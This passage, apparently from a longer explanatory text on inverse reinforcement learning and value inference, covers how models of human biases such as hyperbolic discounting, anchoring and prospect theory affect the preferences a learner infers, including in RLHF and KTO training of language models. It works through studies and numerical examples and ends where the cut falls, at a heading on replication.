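The calculation also treats the discounting as a flaw in how Mara plans. As with akrasia, a researcher could instead put the factor 1/(1 + t) into R, and the machine would then buy the doughnut whenever she was in the shop. Owain Evans, who worked on learners of this kind, gave a similar example in an interview reported in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018). You promise to clean the house, then a friend invites you to a party at the last minute and you can't resist. Evans asked whether this shows a bias or shows that you value living for the moment. He thought learners could make progress with predictable patterns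 such as time inconsistency, but that telling biases from values is difficult or even impossible in general.

### Alice, Beth and the vegetarian cafe

Evans and colleagues built a learner that observes simulated people crossing a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. It has to infer how much a person likes each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, how noisy her choices are, and whether she discounts future utility at all. If she does, the discount factor for a delay t is 1/(1 + kt), and the learner has to infer k too. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a doughnut can be especially tempting from close by.

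People who discount hyperbolically can differ in how they predict their own later choices. A naive person plans as if she will keep weighing outcomes the way she does now. A sophisticated person knows that a doughnut will seem worth more when she is standing next to it, and plans accordingly.

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the vegetarian cafe by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Her route makes little sense for someone who wanted a doughnut from the start, because another branch of the shop is closer. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the cafe.

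From Alice's walk, the learner infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the doughnut, or she would not have headed for it, but not much more, or she would have resisted the doughnut. One walk therefore puts both an upper and a lower limit on the difference in value. If Beth's detour leads towards a noodle shop that happens to be closed, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed. The learner keeps both possibilities open and infers her beliefs and preferences together, so the more likely it is that she thought the shop was open, the more her walk suggests that she likes noodles.

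Evans and his co-authors compared the learner with human judges. They told 120 people that the walkers knew the area, and showed them earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. These judges rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other judges, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth, got no background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned a false belief or a simple preference more often than temptation. For example, they wrote that the walker didn't know about the closer branch or liked the second one better. The learner also gave its highest scores to three of these explanations. It scored temptation lower because temptation produces these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

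In the last test, 50 people saw someone go to the doughnut shop twice and to the cafe once, by Beth's detour, and 54% of them said that she prefers the cafe. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The learner that models it gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and a higher probability when its prior made noisy choices less likely.

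The two percentages measure different things. If every judge had been 59% sure of the cafe, all of them would have chosen it. The sample is also small, with only 50 people. The paper reports a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points, but that is about one standard error for a sample this size, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The result is therefore compatible with an even split. It is still good evidence that people don't just count choices. If they did, nearly everyone would have said that she prefers doughnuts.

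None of these tests compares the learner's inferences with anyone's actual preferences. They show that its inferences about strangers in a simple story roughly match people's, but people may share mistakes about each other. Evans and his co-authors say that finding a better standard is a priority for further work. Later studies have applied the approach to other errors. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds limits on attention to the model of the person and estimates the biases from behaviour.

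### What unlimited data would leave open

A complete bias model needs more than a discounting formula, because a naive person and a sophisticated one can want the same things and act differently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of joining a gym. Before discounting, joining is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. If a reward t steps away is discounted by the factor 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once someone has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person therefore joins but never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. A third type, whom Skalse and Abate call resolute, joins and exercises as she originally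 planned.

Exponential discounting never produces such reversals, because each step of delay shrinks the value of every option by the same proportion. Every other form of discounting can produce them. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, although many experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic.

Skalse and Abate asked how much a learner could find out under ideal conditions, where it knows exactly how the person discounts, whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute, and what her complete policy is. They found that many reward functions still fit her behaviour, and that these imply different best actions for a machine that discounts differently from her.

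When Mara is at the door of the doughnut shop, everything inside is one step away and so has half its full weight. Suppose her reward function changes so that going in gives her an extra 5, while everything she could then do inside, including leaving, gives her 10 less. At the door, the change adds 5 − 10/2 = 0, so she goes in as often as before. Inside, all her options are worse by the same amount, so she makes the same choices. But a machine that weighs every step equally now scores the visit 5 lower. With 500 and 1,000 instead, it would score the visit 500 lower, and with the signs reversed, 500 higher. Her behaviour in this situation fits all of these reward functions equally well.

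This sort of ambiguity does little harm when a person discounts exponentially, because a machine can use her discount factor and the differences cancel out. A machine that used Mara's discounting would risk reproducing the reversals it was supposed to correct, but if it used another kind, the differences would no longer cancel. Skalse and Abate prove that they fail to cancel in nearly every environment, and for every possible reward function, whenever the machine and the person weight the next step differently.

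The problem didn't arise in the doughnut calculation because the learner already knew when each reward arrives and how large the immediate ones are. Evans and colleagues similarly allowed rewards only at restaurants. These extra assumptions are mild, since a reward of 500 for walking through a shop door is implausible. The theorem shows that the prior, rather than the data, has to exclude absurd reward functions, so a learner with a sensible prior can still avoid them.

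Watching someone in several environments may also help. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that studied this for exponential discounters. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result that a learner can imitate an expert without identifying the reward, so a close match to behaviour is not enough.

### When a bias gives more away

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a bias can also make a person's preferences easier to infer, if the learner knows which bias it is. Suppose cake is worth either 1 more or 3 more to Mara than fruit. If she were perfectly rational, she would take cake every time in both cases, so her choices would not reveal which value is right. With Boltzmann noise at β = 1, she takes cake 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so a learner can tell the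 cases apart by how often she chooses fruit. Chan and his co-authors also prove that in some situations, noisy choices reveal the reward completely while perfectly rational ones reveal nothing about it.

To study systematic biases as well, they started from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning over time, and altered one part of it at a time. The equation sets the value of a situation equal to the value of the best available action, which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.

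| Part of the rule | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| Prediction of what will happen | Illusion of control | Misjudges how far chance affects the outcome |
| Prediction of what will happen | Optimism or pessimism | Expects good outcomes, or bad ones, too often |
| Immediate reward | Prospect bias | Weighs losses differently from gains, and is less sensitive to large amounts |
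| Sum of rewards over time | Extremal bias | Cares about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Weight of the future | Myopia, in two versions | Discounts too steeply, or looks only a few steps ahead |
| Weight of the future | Hyperbolic discounting | Puts too much weight on the immediate future |

The study used only simulated people, because an experimenter can't check an inferred reward function against a real person's without first making assumptions about that person's biases.

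The main tests used 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions in each. The learner was given the bias and its strength, and updated its probabilities exactly. For every bias except the prospect bias, at least one strength let the learner infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. With the longest records (30 actions), a certain degree of optimism worked best.

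A biased person's choices can reveal more about her preferences than a rational person's, because a rational person often does the same thing whatever she wants. In one grid, a small prize lay close by and a large prize lay behind a detour around a hole. The rational walker always made the detour, whether or not she valued the small prize. A myopic walker who planned only five steps ahead took the small prize if it was worth anything to her, so her path revealed whether she valued it.

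A driving simulation gave the same result. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much she cared about speed. The learner's log loss is lower when it gives the true reward function a higher probability, and a pure guess would score ln 4 ≈ 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the loss was 1.383. Her driving revealed almost nothing about her reward function, because she merged between the other cars whichever one she had. When she planned three steps ahead, she overtook by leaving the road if she cared enough about speed, and the loss was 0.690, about the same as for a learner that has narrowed four candidates down to two.

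However, most of the biases helped inference only at some strengths, and often did harm at the extremes, so a particular person's biases may well make her preferences harder to infer. The benefit also depends on a good model of the bias. Treating a biased person's mistakes as random noise could be worse than ignoring her behaviour altogether. Chan and his co-authors suggest that people could be trained to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The robot would then know the bias in advance.

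### Prospect theory in the training of language models

The prospect bias in the table is a simplified version of prospect theory, a theory of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It is the best-known case of a psychological finding that arrived as a formula. People judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀, and its felt value is

v = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains

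v = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

The exponent makes people less sensitive to each further dollar, and the factor of 2.25 makes losses count for more than gains. Both numbers are medians from experiments with money gambles, and they vary between people. Suppose Mara can toss a coin to win $200 or lose $100. The gain feels like 106 and the loss like −129, so she refuses. She would want a prize of at least $251. (The theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves out.)

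A learner that assumed she weighs gained and lost dollars equally would have to attribute her refusal to a mistake or a dislike of gambling. With the formula, it can attribute the refusal to her greater sensitivity to losses. The formula also implies that an owner will ask about 2.5 times as much for a mug as someone choosing between the mug and money would value it at, which is close to the ratio of 2.3 found in the mug experiment. But the formula doesn't settle which price is distorted.

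The formula has also been used to train language models. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the Boltzmann rule to fit a reward function to people's comparisons of pairs of responses, then trains the model to score well on it. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable.

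KTO measures a response's gain by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did, on a logarithmic scale. Call this r. The reference point z₀ is an average of the same quantity over the model's responses. For a desirable response, the training maximises

λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For an undesirable response the sign inside the brackets is reversed, and λ_U replaces λ_D. Here β sets how quickly the curve flattens. With β = 0.1, raising r from the reference point to 10 above it lifts the curve from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from 30 above to 40 above lifts it only from 0.95 to 0.98. Extra effort on a response that is already well above the reference point therefore brings little benefit.

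A method that corrected for the bias would treat people's reactions as distorted, invert the formula to infer the undistorted values behind them, and train the model on those values. KTO instead trains the model to maximise the felt value, so it reproduces the bias to the extent that it contains the bias at all.

The method follows the human formula only to a small extent. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original power function with an S-shaped curve because it is easier to optimise. By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so losses count no more than gains. Halving λ_D made undesirable responses count twice as much as desirable ones, close to the 2.25 in the human formula, but the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that people almost certainly don't judge text by a formula made for money gambles.

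KTO did work well as a training method. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5 after KTO and 40.0 after DPO, a popular method that learns from comparisons. KTO's developers suggest that methods like these succeed partly because they reflect human biases. But a mathematics score can't show whether a method has learned what people value. The S-shaped curve is as likely to have helped simply because it is good for optimisation, partly because it makes training ignore responses whose labels look badly wrong. This protects against careless labels but could also discard a correct label on an unusual case. A later paper, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), builds on the same family of training objectives for safety in continuous control.

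Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do try to correct biased feedback. They keep the Boltzmann rule but give every comparison its own β. A language model reads the prompt, the two responses and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × (h − D)))

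where h is a threshold and g sets how sharply β falls around it. A suspect comparison gets a β near 0 and hardly affects the reward function.

The test used questions with a known bias and a less biased answer, such as a famous one about a woman called Linda. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. In the simulated feedback, the biased answer usually won three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it.

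If three comparisons favour the biased answer for each one that favours the correct answer, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if the judge gives the biased comparisons less than a third of the β it gives the correct ones. With g = 10 and h = 0.5, a judge that gives D = 0.8 for the biased choices and 0.2 for the others produces βs of 0.05 and 0.95, which easily meets this condition. A judge that gives 0.55 and 0.45 produces βs of 0.38 and 0.62, so the biased answer still gets the higher reward.

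With the larger set of questions, the judge was a small model that consistently got some kinds of bias backwards. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect this and reverse its verdicts where necessary. This puts into practice Armstrong's idea that a few labels can let us use what a model has already read. The setting was easy, though, because Linda's question has an answer that doesn't depend on what anybody values, while the mug has no correct price to check against. Reducing β also discards Mara's visits to the shop, whereas the correction in the doughnut example uses them to learn how much she likes doughnuts.

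People who give feedback can also have false beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes earlier work by Gong and Zhang, who jointly inferred the reward and the person's beliefs about the consequences of actions. Their method applies the general algorithm to comparisons instead of walks.

### Learning the bias from data

All these methods correct only for biases that somebody has thought of. Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because he underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that he enjoys writing at night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) to motivate a different approach, in which the learner infers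 a person's planning process from data instead of taking it from psychology.

The impossibility theorem meant they couldn't do this without assumptions. They always assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. When some rewards were known, they trained the network on 7,000 maps with those rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour on 1,000 other maps. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate simulated rational people, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the biased behaviour.

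The tests used twelve kinds of simulated person in grids of 14 by 14 squares. For each kind, a machine planned perfectly with the inferred rewards, and its score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that it collected. The table shows the average score and some individual results. In the last column, an exact planning algorithm replaces the network and assumes that the person is close to optimal.

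| Simulated person | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Learns the bias, some rewards known | Learns the bias, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
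| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the bias beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by 7 to 10 points. But with an optimal person, using a network instead of an exact planner lowered the score by about as much, since the exact planner scored 98.1 and the networks that learned the bias scored below 90. The exact planner also did very well with a naive discounter whose choices contained no noise, although it ignored the bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that the network that assumed optimality got similar results because a person who eventually reaches the best square shows where it is, even to a learner that assumes she is optimal. These grids were therefore an easy test for methods that ignore bias. Learning the bias helped most clearly when bias and noise occurred together,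 as with the noisy naive discounter, and in that case only if some rewards were known.

One variant illustrates the impossibility theorem. Without the initial training on rational people, the average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6. Yet this variant predicted the optimal person's actions on new maps more accurately than the full method did (72% against 64%), so someone who compared the two only on those predictions would have preferred it. It had found a planner and rewards that together fitted her behaviour well, but the rewards were nearly useless to a machine acting on her behalf.

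Shah and his co-authors concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a compromise between learning from data and using known human biases, and they expected better networks to improve the results. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, found that a learner does not need the planner. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. They report near-perfect results on the 2019 benchmark, and good results with simulated robot arms even when the demonstrations were very poor. They also prove that, with enough data, the method infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows, if people behave the same way during training and in use.

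That is much less demanding than the 2019 networks, but it depends even more on known rewards, because the examples now supply everything the learner knows about human error. Experimenters can get such examples by setting people a task and telling them what to aim for, but these examples may not apply to the choices that matter most. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so the errors Mara makes while following an experimenter's instructions may not be the ones she makes at a dessert counter. To train the learner on her dessert choices instead, someone would have to label them with what each dessert is worth to her.

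## How errors in the bias model distort the inferred values

Suppose a learner has the right formula for Mara's anchoring but the wrong strength. She stated a price of $38 for the keyboard after writing down a number ending in 80, and with w = 0.3 the learner inferred that it was worth $20 to her. With w = 0.1, the same price gives

38 = 0.9 × V + 0.1 × 80

so V is about $33.30. If a shop sells the keyboard for $30, a machine that uses the second figure will buy it and a machine that uses the first will not.

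Rearranging the formula shows what the error depends on:

V = price − w/(1 − w) × (anchor − price)

The learner multiplies the gap between the anchor and the price by a factor that depends on w. Here the gap is $42, so a modest error in w changes the inferred value by $13. If Mara's number had ended in 40, she would have stated $26, a gap of $14. The two weights would then have given values of $20 and about $24.40, a difference of only about $4.40.

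More data of the same kind would not correct the estimate. Suppose Mara's stated prices vary by about $5 around $38. After one price, a learner with w = 0.1 estimates the value at $33.30, give or take $5.60. After a hundred prices, the estimate is still $33.30, but the margin has shrunk to 56 cents, which leaves almost no probability on the true value of $20.

The learner could detect the error if it also saw a price Mara stated with a different number. If her number ended in 20, she would state $20, and the learner would infer two incompatible values for the same keyboard from the two prices. If it could revise w, it would find that only 0.3 fits both. But Mara's number never changes, and the 2003 experiments suggest that the first number she considered would keep influencing her after she heard others.

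### Good predictions and wrong values

Some errors in a model of a person barely affect its predictions. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but small mistakes about how she pursues it could bring its accuracy below 99%. A learner that selects models by predictive accuracy would then choose the one that is wrong about what she wants.

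Some invented probabilities show the effect of more data. Suppose the "enjoys it" model assigns a 99% probability to another boring day, every day, while the "goal" model assigns 94% to whatever she actually does each day, including finishing on day 100. Over one project, the "enjoys it" model, which is wrong, makes her behaviour 1.8 times as probable as the "goal" model does. Over ten such projects, the ratio grows to about 355. The learner then assigns a high probability to her liking boredom, and a machine acting on that inference will find her more boring things to do.

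Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. The way someone studies might show that she is preparing for an exam, which would give the right model an advantage. They reply that understanding the mechanism does not always improve predictions. For instance, linguists describe sentences as trees, but the most successful language models of the time largely ignored this structure and predicted each word from the words before it. This example shows that the right model can predict less well than a wrong one, but not how often that would happen.

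Offering the woman a shortcut to her goal would show that the "enjoys it" model is wrong, because it predicts that she would decline and she would in fact accept. Some cases have no such test. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in many hypothetical situations but may still be false. The impossibility theorem implies that even endless data from such situations would not correct a standard learner.

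### Can a small error do unlimited damage?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct one is good enough for inferring values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a discouraging answer for the worst case and a more hopeful one for ordinary cases.

They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the true probability divided by the assumed one, averaged over what the person really does, and it is zero when the two agree. The learner picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most probable under its model.

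The worst-case theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any small number ε, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every situation and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared distance between this person's true parameters and the inferred ones is more than half the largest possible.

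One of the paper's examples works like a sweetness dial on a coffee machine, with settings from 0 to 1, where θ is the setting a person likes best. Mara turns the dial to exactly 1, so the learner infers that she loves sweet coffee. But suppose people who hate sweet coffee are a billion times more likely than they otherwise would be to choose a setting in an interval around 1 that is a trillionth wide. They still land in it only a few times in ten thousand, so a model that omits this quirk describes them almost perfectly. Anyone else lands in it about once in a trillion tries. The quirk therefore explains Mara's choice far better than a love of sweet coffee does, and θ is close to 0.

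The construction places the quirk at exactly the action the learner observed, and there is no reason to expect real biases to fall there. Hong and colleagues themselves consider such a case unlikely in practice.

### When the error stays bounded

The hopeful result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. The logarithm of its probability must also curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Under this condition,

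average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the divergence is averaged over the situations the person actually meets. With unlimited data, the reason is fairly simple. The inferred parameters fit the behaviour better than the true ones do under the assumed model, but they can't fit it better than the truth itself. The improvement in fit is therefore at most the divergence. Because the curve bends by at least c, parameters far from the best fit must fit much worse, so a small improvement means a small distance.

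The keyboard example satisfies the condition if Mara's stated prices follow a bell curve around their average. If the keyboard were worth $20 to her, a learner with w = 0.1 would expect her to state $26, but she states $38. The bound limits the error in V to $13.30, which is exactly the error the learner makes. An error within the bound can therefore still be large enough that the learner buys her the wrong thing.

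The bound is also weak when c is small, which happens when behaviour hardly depends on the reward. For a choice between two desserts under the Boltzmann rule, c is the smallest value of β² × P × (1 − P) over the range of rewards considered, where P is the probability of choosing the preferred dessert. If β is 1, the divergence is 0.01 and P never exceeds 73%, the inferred difference in value is off by at most about 0.3. If P can reach 99.9%, that limit rises to about 4.5.

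The condition can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these limits are very loose. With five actions and a maximum reward of 3, the formula for myopia gives a limit of about 500 when a person's discount factor is 0.97 and the learner assumes 0.98. The guarantee is only useful if the divergence is small, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

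In the first experiments, simulated people crossed a grid with a goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava. They had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. Some underestimated that chance and others were myopic, but the learner assumed they were nearly rational. In three layouts, the error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence but less than proportionally, and small divergences produced small errors. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the learner had to infer where the pilot was trying to land.

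Ten people also played the game, and they tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players' pooled behaviour, then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this network with a near-perfect pilot. The more of the human network a model contained, the more accurately the learner inferred the landing site.

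This is encouraging, but every model in the series moved straight towards the truth. Psychology would more likely correct a model one bias at a time, which can make the inferred values less accurate. Suppose a shop's high anchor adds $10 to Mara's price while her impatience to leave takes off $10. A learner that corrects for neither bias gets the right value, but one that corrects only for anchoring gets a value $10 too low. The learner in the experiments also had to infer only a single number, the size of a prize or the position of a landing pad, which it could get wrong in far fewer ways than a person's values.

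### Which departures are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the model are harmless. Let f be the rule the learner assumes people follow in turning rewards into behaviour, and g the rule they actually follow. If the true reward function is R, the learner observes g(R) and finds some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to g if, for every R, every such R′ is equivalent to R. The analysis assumes that data is unlimited and that the learner never observes behaviour that is impossible under its model.

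Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the conditions for three common models, the last of which assumes that people value being unpredictable as well as the reward.

| Assumed model | When the optimal policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
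|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes every action sometimes, and in each situation takes the best actions most often | The person follows the Boltzmann rule, with any β |
| Perfect optimality | Only if the person takes all the best actions and no others, exactly as assumed | Never |
| Maximum causal entropy | Under some other departures, which have no simple description | The person follows this model, with any weight on unpredictability |

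A Boltzmann learner can be wrong about how often Mara makes mistakes and what pattern they follow, and still identify what to serve her, as long as her most frequent choice in every situation is the best one. This guarantee fails for the biases that matter most, such as a temptation that makes her usually take cake when fruit is better for her.

The stronger standard matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose Mara prefers fruit to yoghurt and yoghurt to cake, but takes fruit 60% of the time, cake 25% and yoghurt 15%, because the cake is on display. The learner correctly ranks fruit first but wrongly ranks cake above yoghurt, so its machine serves cake when the fruit runs out.

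Another theorem shows that if the learner is wrong about either how the person discounts the future or what her actions lead to, nearly any natural model loses even the weaker guarantee. A wrong discount factor causes the same problem as in the doughnut shop example, where rewards that cancel out under one discount factor no longer do so under another. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

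These conditions require exact equivalence, but Skalse and Abate expect that nearly correct assumptions would usually give similar policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), however, they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate's negative results rest on different assumptions from the experiments by Hong and colleagues, which they seem to contradict. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single set of reward parameters, and their learner chooses among only a few sensible possibilities. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including one that gives 500 for walking through a shop door. They note in the earlier paper that their negative results may not hold if the reward function comes from a restricted set. How much error in the bias model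 a learner can tolerate thus depends partly on how much is already known about what people could plausibly want.

### Raters who imagine a different driver

Training a language model on human comparisons also relies on a model of the people who make them, usually the Boltzmann rule. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested the hypothesis that raters also consider what the system they are training is capable of. A short road along a cliff is the better route for an expert driver but not for a clumsy one, so two raters with identical values could disagree about it if they judge the system's driving skill differently.

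Their experiment used videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, both cars obeyed the law, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. The people who had seen bad driving favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). A randomly chosen person from the bad-driving group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

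Dandekar and colleagues call the effect small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. They recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, after attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups. They also kept only answers given with extreme confidence. A film of a crash might make people think about safety without changing their view of the car. However, in their written comments, participants rated the car's abilities lower after watching the bad driving. The study is moderate evidence that beliefs about the system affect ratings, and a standard learner would wrongly infer a stronger preference for safety over speed from the extra caution.

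It isn't obvious which belief the learner should correct towards. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the rater thought it did. When half of the agent's moves were random, a rater who knew this produced an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for one who expected perfect control. When the agent had perfect control, a rater who knew this produced 7.9, compared with 3.5 for one who expected half the moves to be random. At 10% random moves, however, the rater who expected perfect control did better than the one who was right. Still, assuming the best possible agent can be a mistake if the trained agent will fall short of it. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the system's limits, which corrects the raters' beliefs without changing the learner's model.

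### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter and colleagues lower β when a language model judges that a bias influenced the choice, without trying to change the raters themselves. They used two sets of questions, one with 205 questions on eight biases, including anchoring and sunk costs, and one with about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases.

| Model, tested on the larger set | Unbiased answers |
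|---|---|
| Before training on the comparisons | 42.4% |
| Trained with β = 1 for every comparison | 1.8% |
| Trained with β adjusted case by case | 67.6% |

In the middle row, where the model of the rater is wrong, the simulated feedback favoured the unbiased answer a quarter of the time, but the trained model hardly ever gave it. Even when the reward function scores the biased answer only somewhat higher, training pushes the model to give that answer almost every time. Other fixed values of β did no better, because β changes the size of the difference in reward but not which answer scores higher.

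For the same reason, β must depend on the answer chosen, not just on the question. When Horter and colleagues lowered β according to how likely a question was to provoke a bias, accuracy on the smaller set was 9.4%, about the same as with no adjustment. Lowering β equally for everyone who answers a question leaves the biased answers in the majority. When they based the adjustment on the chosen answer instead, accuracy rose to 54.6%, because the minority who had avoided the bias now counted for more.

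The gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. On the larger set, the judge was right about more than 85% of the comparisons for 21 kinds of bias, and the adjusted model's accuracy on each rose by over 80 percentage points. For four other kinds, the judge did little better than guessing, and the model's accuracy rose by one point at most. The model's accuracy also fell as the feedback became more biased, from 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and unbiased preferences to 53.5% with five biased preferences to each unbiased one. On the smaller set, the adjusted model's lead over the untrained one was not statistically significant, as there were only 21 test questions.

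Because all the raters were simulated, the results show that the method can remove a known distortion, but not that it recovers what real raters want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks being paternalistic. They defend this by saying they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence doesn't cover cases like the coffee mug, where nobody knows which price is the mistake.

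### When a rough correction beats none

Using no bias model amounts to assuming that the bias has zero strength. For Mara's keyboard, this means taking her $38 as its value to her when the true value is $20. Assuming w = 0.1 greatly understates the bias, but the resulting estimate of $33.30 is still closer. The rearranged formula shows that a correction in the right direction is better than none as long as it is less than twice as large as it should be. If the true w is 0.3, any assumed weight between 0 and 0.46 improves on no correction.

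The rule also shows how a rough correction can do harm. If the weights estimated from the 2003 averages are right, a learner that used 0.3 for everything would improve its estimates for five of the six products. For the chocolates, whose weight is only 0.14, it would remove more than twice the real effect and end up further from the truth than if it had ignored anchoring. A correction in the wrong direction makes the estimate worse at any strength.

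Simulations give similar results when the learner assumes the right kind of bias. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference far more than differences between biases did. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), simulated users judged the uncertain results of a robot's movements by a version of prospect theory. A learner that modelled this inferred a better reward function than one that assumed users weigh outcomes by their probabilities. The researchers have not yet tested it on people. In both studies, the researchers gave the simulated people biases from their own list, which favours the learner that uses that list.

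A learner can reduce the risk by treating the bias as a possibility. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed she was rational apart from random noise was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A learner that allowed that she might be rational or might discount hyperbolically, to an unknown degree, never became confident of that.

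The same approach would give a range of values for Mara's keyboard. If w could be anything from 0.14 to 0.49, the range of those estimates from 2003, her price of $38 implies a value of at most $31 and possibly below zero. That is enough to stop a machine from paying $35, which a learner with no bias model would have treated as a bargain. To decide on an offer of $15, the machine would need better evidence about how strongly the number affected her.

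## How reliable and how general the findings are

The range of weights that stopped a machine from paying $35 for Mara's keyboard came from a single set of experiments, and the calculation assumed their averages were accurate. A learner that assumed psychology research was roughly true would treat every paper this way. The harm would depend on how many published effects are real and how much the published figures exaggerate them.

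### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

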